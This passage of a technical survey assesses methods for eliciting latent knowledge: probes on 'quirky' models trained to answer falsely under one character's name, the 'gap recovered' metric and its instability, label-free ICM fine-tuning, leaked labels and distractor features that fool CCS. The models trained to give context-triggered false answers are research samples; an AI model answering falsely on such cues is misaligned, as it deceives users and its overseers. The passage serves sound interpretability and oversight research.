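If the method is a probe but the floor and ceiling are the model's own answers as Bob and as Alice, the ratio mixes the effect of the false answers with the effect of reading the model in a different way. A probe reads an earlier layer, and it has had training on the task that the output layer may not have used well. Using probes for all three scores removes most of the effect of reading the model differently.

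In a follow-up, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) made quirky versions of Mamba 2.8b, a recurrent network, and BTLM 3b, a transformer like the models in the original study. On hard multiplication questions, Mamba's own answers had an AUROC of 0.49 as Bob and only 0.63 as Alice. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, trained on Alice's easy questions, scored 0.85 on Bob's hard ones. With the model's answers as floor and ceiling, it would have recovered 2.6 times the gap between them.

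### How much of the gap each probe recovered

The table gives the average results that Mallen and colleagues report. The principal-component method is the PCA variant from the original CCS experiments.

| Probe | Training examples | Labels in training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Bob's contexts | True labels | 0.984 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | True labels | 0.75 |
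| CCS | Alice's easy questions | None | 0.54 |
| Principal-component method | All examples | None | 0.36 |
| CCS | All examples | None | 0.15 |

The first row, from a supervised oracle, is the most useful for interpreting the others. The oracle recovered 0.984 of the gap, so the truth is almost as easy to read when the model answers falsely as when it answers truthfully. The other probes fell short because they learned a direction that didn't carry over well enough. If the oracle had recovered only 0.75, logistic regression trained on Alice's questions would have found all that it could, and the missing quarter would have been due to the model.

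Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 0.89 of the gap when only the name changed between training and testing, and 0.75 when the questions also became harder. So moving from easy to hard questions seems to have reduced recovery at least as much as moving from true to false answers. The comparison is rough, because the floor and ceiling can change with the difficulty of the questions.

CCS used no labels in either of its rows, but the 0.54 still depends on some supervision, because someone had to know that the model was truthful in Alice's contexts and which questions were easy. Without that selection, CCS fell to 0.15. In Alice's contrast pairs, the true text is also the one that matches the model's answer. In Bob's pairs, these are often different texts. The CCS loss only requires that exactly one text in each pair be right, so a probe that tracks what Bob would say can satisfy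 it as well as a probe that tracks the truth.

That can't be the whole explanation, since the principal-component method had the same unlabelled examples and recovered more than twice as much. Paulo and colleagues found an even larger difference. Moving from Alice's easy questions to all examples lowered the average AUROC of CCS on Bob's hard questions from 0.71 to 0.54 on Mamba and from 0.70 to 0.54 on BTLM. The principal-component method lost only 0.02 on each model. On Mamba's sentiment questions, CCS dropped from 0.98 to 0.51, close to chance, while the principal-component method went from 0.98 to 0.97. Since a simple label-free method could still find a direction that tracked the truth, much of the loss must come from how CCS trains. This is a useful replication on new models, but not an independent one, because Belrose worked on both papers.

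### When the floor and ceiling nearly coincide

Some results for single datasets are very strange, which the averages don't show. For the "authors" and "capitals" datasets, Mallen and colleagues report values such as −23.80 and 5.38. Taken literally, these mean that one probe lost almost 24 times the gap and another recovered more than five times the gap.

These values mostly reflect the denominator, which is the gap between the floor and the ceiling, and are little evidence about the probes. AUROC ranges from 0 to 1, so the method and the floor can differ by at most 1. For the ratio to be −23.80, the floor and the ceiling must be within 1/23.80, or about 0.04, of each other. The ratio could be negative because the probe scored below the floor, or because the probe scored above the floor and the ceiling was below it.

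Paulo and colleagues report scores for every dataset, so we can see how this happens. The next table uses their results for BTLM. The probe is logistic regression on contrast pairs, trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. They don't report a floor or ceiling probe, so the table uses the model's own answers to hard questions in their place, despite the drawback described above. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

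| Dataset | Floor (model as Bob) | Probe | Ceiling (model as Alice) | Headroom | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.02 | −5.00 |
| Hemisphere | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Science questions | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Sentiment | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Sentence inference | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | −0.02 | −2.50 |
| Authors | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
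| Addition | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Multiplication | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −4.00 |
| Squaring | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.23 | −0.04 |

On capitals, the model's answers rank true statements well under either name, so there are few false answers for a probe to correct. On modular addition, the ranking is poor under either name, so there may be little knowledge to recover. Both datasets therefore have almost no gap between the floor and the ceiling, and both produce large negative ratios. On sentence inference, the probe scored above both the floor and the ceiling, but its ratio was −2.50 because the ceiling is below the floor.

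The "Authors" dataset has the widest gap in this table, although it was one of the troublesome datasets in the 2023 study. It was troublesome again in 2025, when neither Mistral 7B nor Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer differently for Bob. So the headroom depends on both the model and the dataset, and researchers have to measure it for each combination.

Johnston and colleagues check whether the model has learned the behaviour before they test anything. They ask the same question under both characters' names and measure how much better the model fits each character's labels under that character's own name. They call the average difference "quirkiness". They left out five combinations of model and dataset where the model hadn't learned the behaviour, since there would have been nothing unusual to detect. The same check would catch some cases where gap recovered is meaningless, but not a dataset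 where both reference probes are poor.

### How errors spread into the ratio

A little algebra shows why a narrow gap does so much damage. Let m be the method's true score, f the floor and c the ceiling. The headroom is H = c − f, and the gap recovered is

R = (m − f) / H

Suppose an experiment measures the three scores with errors Δm, Δf and Δc. The measured ratio is then

R′ = (m + Δm − f − Δf) / (H + Δc − Δf)

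Subtracting R and replacing m − f with RH gives

R′ − R = [Δm − (1 − R)Δf − RΔc] / (H + Δc − Δf)

When the errors are small compared with the headroom, the denominator is close to H. An error in the method's score then enters the ratio with weight 1, an error in the floor with weight (1 − R) and an error in the ceiling with weight R, and the headroom divides all of them. If the three errors are independent, with standard errors σₘ, σ_f and σ_c, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

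σ_R ≈ √[σₘ² + (1 − R)²σ_f² + R²σ_c²] / H

The exact position of the ceiling hardly matters for a method near the floor, where R is close to 0, and the exact position of the floor hardly matters for a method near the ceiling. When R is between 0 and 1, neither weight exceeds 1, so the risk of a large error in R comes from dividing by H. Outside that range, the weights grow too.

If every AUROC in the BTLM table had a standard error of 0.01, the ratio for "authors" would be 0.73 with a standard error of about 0.02. The ratio for "capitals" would be −5.00 with a standard error of about 4, and even that is too small, because the approximation assumes that the headroom is large compared with the errors. Rounding alone could put the ratio for "capitals" anywhere from about −3 to −11, because its scores are given to only two decimal places.

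If the true headroom is 0.02 and the floor and ceiling each have an independent error of 0.01, the measured headroom would be negative about 8% of the time, which would flip the sign of the ratio. When the measured headroom is near zero, the ratio can be almost any size, so averaging it over repeated experiments would not reliably converge to a sensible number.

In practice the errors aren't independent. The method and the floor are both scored on Bob's questions, so an unusually easy sample raises both scores, and part of the error cancels. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty better by repeatedly resampling the test questions, recalculating all three scores each time and measuring the spread of the ratios. This procedure leaves out the variation due to the training examples unless the researchers also retrain the probes.

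Lopsided labels make the three scores less certain. In the version of the datasets that Johnston and colleagues used, more than 99% of the easy science questions were labelled "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones "false". Paulo and colleagues left out the population dataset when testing their detectors because its easy questions were all true. AUROC doesn't favour the more common label, but its precision depends on the number of examples with the rarer one. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.8 measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.014 if half the answers are true and about 0.085 if only ten are.

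### Averaging before dividing

Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROC scores first and then calculated one ratio from the averages. The alternative is to calculate a ratio for every dataset and average those, which sounds equivalent but isn't. The two methods give very different answers for the BTLM table:

- The average of the 11 ratios is −0.60, which suggests that the probe did much worse than the floor.
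- The ratio of the averages is 0.51, which suggests that it recovered half of the gap.

Capitals, sentence inference and modular addition cause nearly all of the difference between the average of the ratios and the ratio of the averages. Without them, the first rises from −0.60 to 0.61, while the second rises only from 0.51 to 0.55.

The second method is more stable because it weights each dataset by its headroom. On dataset i, the probe's improvement over the floor equals HᵢRᵢ, so averaging first gives

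ΣHᵢRᵢ / ΣHᵢ

A dataset with almost no headroom then has almost no weight, however extreme its ratio. So researchers don't have to choose which datasets to exclude, which they could otherwise do after seeing the results.

Averaging first makes the result more stable, but it also gives more weight to datasets with wide gaps. "Authors", addition and subtraction account for 62% of the total headroom in the BTLM table, so the figure of 0.51 mostly describes three of the 11 datasets. That figure is the share of the total gap that the probe closed, and estimating how the probe would do on a typical dataset requires the individual scores. Averaging first also doesn't help when all the datasets have narrow gaps, since the total headroom is then small as well.

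A paper should therefore report all three scores for each dataset, as well as the three averages behind the ratio. Where a dataset's headroom is within measurement error, it is better to leave the ratio blank and give the difference between the method and the floor. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) does something similar when comparing how well a trading model seems to predict past data with how well it predicts new data. Its main measure is a difference, because the ratio is undefined when there is almost no real predictive success to divide by.

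Raw scores also show when two ratios have different denominators. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) studies how well a chain of AI agents recovers from a mistake at an early step. One of its ratios divides by the fault-free score under the same conditions, and another divides by a fixed ceiling. For the model Qwen3-14B, the two ratios started at 0.368 and 0.221, while the accuracies behind them were 0.208 and 0.192. Most of the difference between the ratios came from their denominators, and the paper prints the accuracies so that readers can see this.

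In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested several probing methods on what they call the Quirky LM dataset. With Llama 3 8B, their own method got 83.1% accuracy, CCS got 76.8% and a direct linear probe got 71.3%. Their main results don't include a floor (the accuracy of the model's false answers) or a ceiling (the accuracy of a probe trained on true labels in the same contexts), so the 6.3-point lead over CCS could be most of the headroom or a small part of it.

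## Label-free fine-tuning that matches training on gold labels

Unlike a probe, internal coherence maximization (ICM) changes the model. A pretrained model labels a set of examples, and researchers then fine-tune it on its own labels. The natural skyline is the same model fine-tuned in the same way on gold labels. In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that ICM matched this skyline on two benchmarks and, on a third, beat training on labels from human raters.

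A follow-up in January 2026 found that much simpler methods close most of the same gap. It also found that more gold labels raise the skyline by about 10 points, while the label-free methods' scores mostly stay the same.

### How ICM chooses its labels

Every ICM task is a set of claims to label "True" or "False". In GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, each claim is a worked solution that may be wrong. In TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, each claim is an answer to a question. In Alpaca, each claim states that one chatbot response is more helpful and harmless than another.

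ICM looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. To score a set of labels, it hides one label, puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and D is the whole labelled set. This score is called mutual predictability, and its maximum is 0. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the score is −10.5. At 0.6, it is −51.1. Correct labels should score well, because a model with some notion of truth can infer the pattern and predict the rest.

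Unfortunately, labelling everything "True" is also a very predictable pattern. ICM therefore subtracts a count of contradictions, I(D):

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The researchers write the rules for which claims contradict each other. For example, two solutions to a maths problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The constant α sets the weight of predictability and is normally 50.

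Taken literally, this formula penalises contradictions very lightly. The sum counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so a contradiction lowers U by 2. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.50 to a little over 0.52 is enough to offset this. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

With 2,560 examples there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try. The search goes like this:

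1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical link to examples that already have labels.
3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable, given the labels so far.
4. If it contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the best one if it raises U.
5. Keep the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).

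The search repeats steps 2 to 5 and can return to an example to correct its label. T is a "temperature" that falls over time, an idea borrowed from simulated annealing. A high temperature early on lets the search accept some changes that lower U, so that it doesn't get stuck. T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.8 after 100 iterations. Over that period, the chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 drops from 61% to 6%.

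ICM is less prone to sign ambiguity than CCS because its prompts contain the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned. When Wen and colleagues started the search with entirely wrong labels, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

### Gold labels and human labels as references

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the zero-shot figures rounded. The model was Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two, with 2,048 to 2,560 training examples.

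| Dataset | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | ICM compared with training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | Matches gold labels |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | Matches gold labels |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | Beats human labels |

Wen and colleagues at first thought these results were too good to be true. They reran the experiments from a file without any labels, and one of them replicated the findings on another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with separate code. But the result depends on model size. With the 8B model, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels on TruthfulQA.

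The Alpaca reference is weaker than the other two because each training label comes from one person, while each test label is the majority view of four people, which is less noisy. A label-free model can therefore beat a model trained on the single-person labels and still perform far worse than a model trained on correct labels would.

Human labels were weaker still on a task that Wen and colleagues chose because language models are much better at it than people. The model is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs. On the 48 pairs used as examples in a prompt, their labels were 53.8% accurate, close to the 50% expected by chance. ICM reached about 80%, the same as gold labels.

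Zero-shot prompting scored about 65% in this experiment. If human accuracy were the skyline, ICM's gap recovered would be (80 − 65) / (60 − 65) = −3, a very poor score for a method that beat both references by at least 15 points. Human accuracy therefore can't replace a supervised oracle, but it is still worth reporting because people would have to use human labels on a task like this.

In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used the data used to train a commercial chatbot. They trained two reward models, which score chatbot responses, one on ICM's labels and the other on human labels. The ICM version scored 75.0% on a standard accuracy test, and the human-label version scored 72.2%. They then used each reward model to train a chat assistant. Another Anthropic reward model judged the two assistants head-to-head and preferred the ICM one in 60% of comparisons. However, the publicly released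 Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had far more training, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. That assistant is a fair control for this experiment, but it is much weaker than what a company can achieve with human supervision.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They had a model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentions the sun, and labeled that one as better. ICM did no better than chance. A model could learn this odd preference from gold labels, but not from its own idea of a good poem. So the gap between chance and a gold-label skyline can include information that no label-free method could find. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, lists this as one of two main limitations. The other is that ICM can't handle long inputs, because many examples have to fit in one prompt.

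### How much simpler methods recover

ICM combines several ingredients, and the original experiments didn't show which were needed. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested methods that take less compute and each keep one or two of these ingredients. They used the same datasets and compared the results with two skylines, a prompt with many gold-labelled examples and fine-tuning on gold labels.

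| Method | Share of the gap to many-shot gold prompting | Share of the gap to gold fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

A random-label prompt contains a few examples, half labeled "True" and half "False" at random. These labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model what the questions look like and which words to answer with. On Alpaca, one example with a random label comes within a point of a prompt with gold labels. On GSM8K, random labels raise accuracy by about 10 points to 61% and then stop helping, while gold labels raise it by about 17 points to 68%.

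**Bootstrapping** starts with the model's zero-shot predictions, which serve as labels in an eight-example prompt. The model uses that prompt to label a fresh batch, and those labels go into a 128-example prompt. If each round's labels are more accurate than the last, the next prompt is better too. Accuracy on TruthfulQA improved with each round, while accuracy on GSM8K improved little until the second. Passing on only the most confident predictions, 64 "True" and 64 "False" out of 512, helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two.

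The method enforces consistency much as ICM does, but without the search. For each maths problem, it finds the solution that the model is most confident is correct. It labels that solution "True", along with any others that give the same number, and labels the rest "False". If the model doesn't favour "True" for any solution, the method labels them all "False". For a pair of chatbot responses, it accepts whichever of the two opposite claims the model is more confident in. The researchers apply these rules only to the training examples. The GSM8K test set has exactly one right and one wrong solution per problem, so using the rules there would give the method information it might not have in real use.

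During fine-tuning, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512 with its updated weights. After three passes through the training set, it answers the test questions zero-shot. On Alpaca and GSM8K, correcting the zero-shot labels for consistency and training on those was almost enough, with no examples in the prompt.

A paper that reports recovering 90% of the gap on one of these datasets may show very little about its own method, because random labels recover as much in the best case. Random labels are therefore a more informative floor than zero-shot prompting for measuring what a method's choice of labels adds. On GSM8K, with a random-label floor of 61 and a skyline of 68, a method that scores 66 recovers 0.71 of the gap. With a zero-shot floor of 51, it would recover 0.88.

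Wen and colleagues attributed most of ICM's success to mutual predictability. In one test, they randomly corrupted gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with the corrupted labels did substantially worse, so the benefit of ICM's labels can't come from accuracy alone. Shrivastava and colleagues instead found bootstrapping and consistency to be the most useful parts. The two accounts overlap, because a bootstrapped label is the model's prediction given other labels, so bootstrapping tends to make labels mutually predictable without calculating the score. The test with corrupted labels doesn't separate the accounts, because bootstrapped labels also contain the model's own kind of mistakes rather than random ones.

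Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical reason to group the methods together. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, which a model can compute one answer at a time:

coherence = log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x₃, y₁, y₂) + …

Under certain conditions, simple bootstrapping approximately maximises this quantity. ICM maximises a similar quantity in which each label depends on all the others, including later ones. The difference matters when two labels support each other and nothing else supports either. ICM's score can rate both as nearly certain, while the coherence formula scores whichever comes first without support from the other.

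On this account, the supervision comes from the model's pretraining text. Qiu and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of methods that penalise improbable sets of answers, judging probability with a distribution as close as possible to the one that produced the data gives the best worst-case guarantee. A pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that distribution. The theory predicts that the method will fail where the pretrained model is a poor guide to the labels, as with the sun poems. The paper's experiments are preliminary, though, and don't compare coherence with other penalties in the same family.

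A later version of the ICM paper describes a method for data too long or too numerous to fit in prompts. The method splits the examples into groups, fine-tunes a model on all but one group, and uses that model to relabel the group left out. It then corrects contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction and repeats the process. Without annealing or label-by-label search, this method is even closer to bootstrapping with consistency and hard to distinguish from it.

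The simple methods are also far cheaper. To decide on one label, the original ICM has to recalculate mutual predictability, which means running the model once for every example labelled so far. Labelling 256 examples therefore takes at least 33,000 runs, and twice as many examples take four times as many runs. It took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. (The first version of the ICM paper gave the cost as two to four "forward passes" per example, meaning runs of the model. The later version calls the same figures "iterations", and each iteration can take hundreds of passes.)

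### More gold labels raise the skyline

The original experiments used only about 2,000 training examples per dataset, but GSM8K and Alpaca each have more than ten times that many with gold labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, gold fine-tuning improved by around 10 points. Most of the label-free methods they tried didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data.

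A rise of that size lowers the fraction of the gap recovered even if the method performs as well as before. With a floor of 50%, for instance, the fraction recovered by a method that stays at 79% would fall from 0.97 to 0.73 if the skyline rose from 80% to 90%.

Shrivastava and colleagues explain the widening gap by distinguishing eliciting from teaching. Training on a small set of labels mostly gets a model to use abilities it already has, while training on a large set probably also teaches it something new. On this view, the skyline from 2,000 labels is the fairer test of elicitation.

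This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The runs that collapsed can't have hit the limit of the model's knowledge, because the same methods had done much better with fewer examples. In those runs the model relabelled its own data during training, so errors could build on each other. The researchers tried fixing one set of labels in advance for two of the methods, bootstrapping and random labels, each with consistency. This prevented the collapse, but the large training set still gave no improvement over the small one.

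That is consistent with the method having already elicited all of the model's relevant ability. Systematic mistakes in the labels would also produce this result. More data averages out random errors, but if a model always accepts a certain kind of faulty solution, 30,000 labels will contain that mistake just as 2,000 do. The model might be able to recognize those solutions as faulty, with the method failing to elicit that ability. Separating these explanations would take an independent measure of the model's abilities before training, which the size of the gain from gold labels can't provide.

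Training on 2,000 gold labels can also teach a model things, and nobody has shown that the amount is negligible. We can conclude only that the 2,000-label skyline involves less teaching than the larger one.

ICM's results with larger models show a similar pattern. In the later version of their paper, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 512 or 5,000 pairs of responses. Increasing the number of unlabelled pairs from 512 to 5,000 raised ICM's score from 0.63 to 0.69 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.74 to 0.79 with Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, ICM beat reward models trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet.

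When the human-supervised models also got 5,000 labels, ICM was still slightly ahead with Haiku but fell behind with Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two hard sets of questions, where most reward models scored close to chance but the Sonnet model with 5,000 human labels scored 0.66. Wen and colleagues say that a model's existing abilities limit what unsupervised methods can do, much as the follow-up does. They still expect these methods to outperform human supervision once models are broadly better than people at the tasks.

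The choice of skyline therefore depends on how many good labels people can feasibly produce. A label-free method that matches training on 2,000 gold labels is very useful for a difficult task where people can produce only a few hundred. If they can produce 30,000, a label-free method that stops improving early would be a poor substitute for training on them.

### A better prompt raises the floor

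The prompts in the original ICM experiments ended with a trailing space. Llama models usually treat a space as the start of the next word. A separate space is rare in ordinary text and mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random-label accuracy by more.

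A prompt that weakens the baseline makes the gap between baseline and skyline look larger than it is. A better baseline hardly changes the fraction of the gap closed by a method that is level with the skyline, so the claim that ICM matches training on gold labels still holds, though there was less room for improvement than it seemed. When a method falls slightly short of the skyline, a better baseline narrows the gap, so the same shortfall is a larger fraction of it and looks worse.

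On the author-gender task, the original experiment had a zero-shot score of about 65% and a gold-label score of about 80%. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran both, they got about 75% and 78%. They aren't sure why, but suspect that differences in the prompt are part of the reason. The gap between the two scores shrank from 15 points to 3, so one point of accuracy went from 0.07 of the gap to 0.33.

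| Method's accuracy | Gap recovered with references 65 and 80 | Gap recovered with references 75 and 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| 76 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 77 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 78 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

A method with 74% accuracy closes most of the gap in one experiment and scores below the floor in the other. If each of the rerun's approximate scores were off by half a point, one point of accuracy could equal 0.25 to 0.5 of the gap. With such a small gap, matching gold prompting on this task after one round of bootstrapping isn't very impressive. Random labels did significantly worse than zero-shot.

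The higher floor also changes what the task shows about superhuman ability. In the original figures, zero-shot prompting beat the human annotators by 5 points and ICM added another 15. In the rerun, zero-shot prompting alone beat the annotators by 15 points, so most of the model's advantage over people was available through zero-shot prompting in the right format.

The stray space also complicates comparisons between ICM and the simple methods. Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from the original paper, whose prompts had the space, while their own methods used prompts without it. As they point out, the better prompt may explain some of the simple methods' good results against ICM. The gaps recovered in their first results table don't have this problem, because Shrivastava and colleagues measured the floor, the methods and the skylines themselves.

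### Leaked labels and failed reproductions

The consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses some information from the gold labels. Anthropic's summary of ICM describes the rule as a ban on labelling two different answers to a question as correct. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used in the experiments required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

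For example, the proposed answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a national capital include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same gold label. A model that has learned that London is a capital will reject it, and the rule then forces the model to reject Saint Petersburg too, whether or not it has learned anything about that city. The rule also makes it harder to label all four "True", since they contradict one another.

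A rule like this reveals a lot about the labels, because it leaves only two of the 32 possible labellings of five answers to one question. Suppose a model judges each answer correctly 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Choosing between the two remaining labellings by majority would then give the correct one 84% of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, so their own TruthfulQA figures for methods with consistency have the same flaw.

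It is unclear how much of ICM's 90.9% comes from this leak. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency term, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, which suggests that most of the score didn't depend on the leak. *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a small independent reimplementation by mychiffonn, left out the step that repairs contradictions and got between 56% and 60% on 100 TruthfulQA examples. That is no better than the zero-shot score in the original paper, but the reimplementation used different models and too few examples to settle much.

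Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble with the official ICM code too. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would be cheating, because finding it requires gold labels. The ICM team confirmed that the settings matched the paper's, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues about similar problems. The LessWrong discussion of the follow-up contains no further reply from the ICM team.

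A newer study, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), did get ICM to work. It used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party. ICM labelled a set of survey questions for each group, and those labels were included in the prompt for new questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompts with ICM labels scored 71.7% on an international survey and 81.9% on an American one, against 71.2% and 81.0% for gold labels. Feng was also on the original ICM team, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

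Mahbub and colleagues also repeated the test with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had been randomly changed to make them less coherent. Prompts with these labels scored about 8 points lower on both surveys, and no better than zero-shot prompting on the international one. On Alpaca, by contrast, completely random labels did nearly as well as gold ones. The model mainly needed to see the format there, while the survey prompts had to convey what a particular group of people believes.

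Other models matched gold labels less consistently. On the international survey, only the 70B model fully matched them, and most of the other five recovered half to two thirds of the gain. The smallest, OLMo 3 7B, did worse with ICM's labels than with no examples on three of the four datasets. The study also has no bootstrapping baseline, so it doesn't show whether bootstrapping would have done as well with less compute. Canavan and colleagues chose bootstrapping over ICM for their own tests because its labels are about as accurate and take much less compute, but they found that bootstrapping does considerably worse on less convenient datasets.

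## Tests with distracting features, skewed training sets and unanswerable questions

Bootstrapping recovered most of the gap on datasets that suited it. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that their training sets were roughly balanced and had no prominent features to distract from the truth. Real data may be skewed or full of distracting features, and some questions may have no right answer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran the first tests under worse conditions in 2023. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they added distracting features to the prompts used for CCS. In the clearest case, the label-free probes picked up the distracting feature and fell to 50% accuracy on the original task, while a probe trained on labels still worked. Canavan and colleagues ran a wider set of tests in 2026 and found no method that did reliably well on any of their three challenges.

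### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

CCS trains a probe to give confident, opposite probabilities to the two texts in a contrast pair. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can do this perfectly even when its outputs don't depend on which text is true.

Take any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, let h(q) be 1 if the question begins with "What" and 0 if it doesn't. Then define a probe that gives the "Yes" text and the "No" text these probabilities:

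p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0. The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0 because h is always 0 or 1. No probe can have a lower loss. The probe's final answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so it answers "Yes" to every question that begins with "What" and "No" to all the others. The same construction works for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of answering 1,000 questions.

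A second proof covers probes whose loss isn't zero. If a probe gives the two texts 0.8 and 0.3, replacing each probability p with 1 − p gives 0.2 and 0.7, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The original confidence loss changes from 0.09 to 0.04, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version, which gives 0.04 both times. A truth probe can therefore be turned into a "What" probe with the same loss by reversing its answers to only the questions where the two disagree. The sign ambiguity of CCS is the special case in which every answer is reversed.

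The proofs show that these probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. However, when the activations have far more dimensions than there are training questions, as in the original GPT-J experiments, a linear probe can fit almost any set of answers to those questions. Which set it learns depends on where training starts and on what stands out in the activations. Schouten and Bloem measured the influence of what stands out, using film reviews. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction along which the activations vary most. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

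### Inserted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on Chinchilla 70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random seeds. They used an untrained random probe as the lower reference point and logistic regression trained on the correct labels as the upper one.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, the label-free methods classified sentiment well before the words were added, but their accuracy fell to 50% afterwards. PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly from many starting points but not from others.

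CCS could learn this even though both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and have a high loss, so the probe must detect a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Suppose the model has a direction along which activations score +1 for those two combinations and −1 for the other two. The average score over all the "positive" texts is 0, because half of them end in each word, so the usual centring does not change the scores. The "positive" text then scores 2 more than the "negative" text in every "Banana" pair and 2 less in every "Shed" pair. A probe using this direction can therefore give the two texts confident, opposite probabilities, which produce a low CCS loss.

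The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. On Chinchilla, the label-free probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar effect.

Farquhar and colleagues mention that the probes may just detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. This explanation fits the results as well as the idea that the probes found what the model represents Alice as believing.

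In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering questions about a text's topic correctly, except when the topic was a company, where she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers, so this result is much weaker than the first two.

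### Why the labelled probe matters

A probe trained with labels can show whether the extra words removed information about the right answer, as in the earlier experiment that added "That's right!" to GPT-J's prompts. If the probe still recovers the right answer from the same activations, the label-free method failed because it found a different feature.

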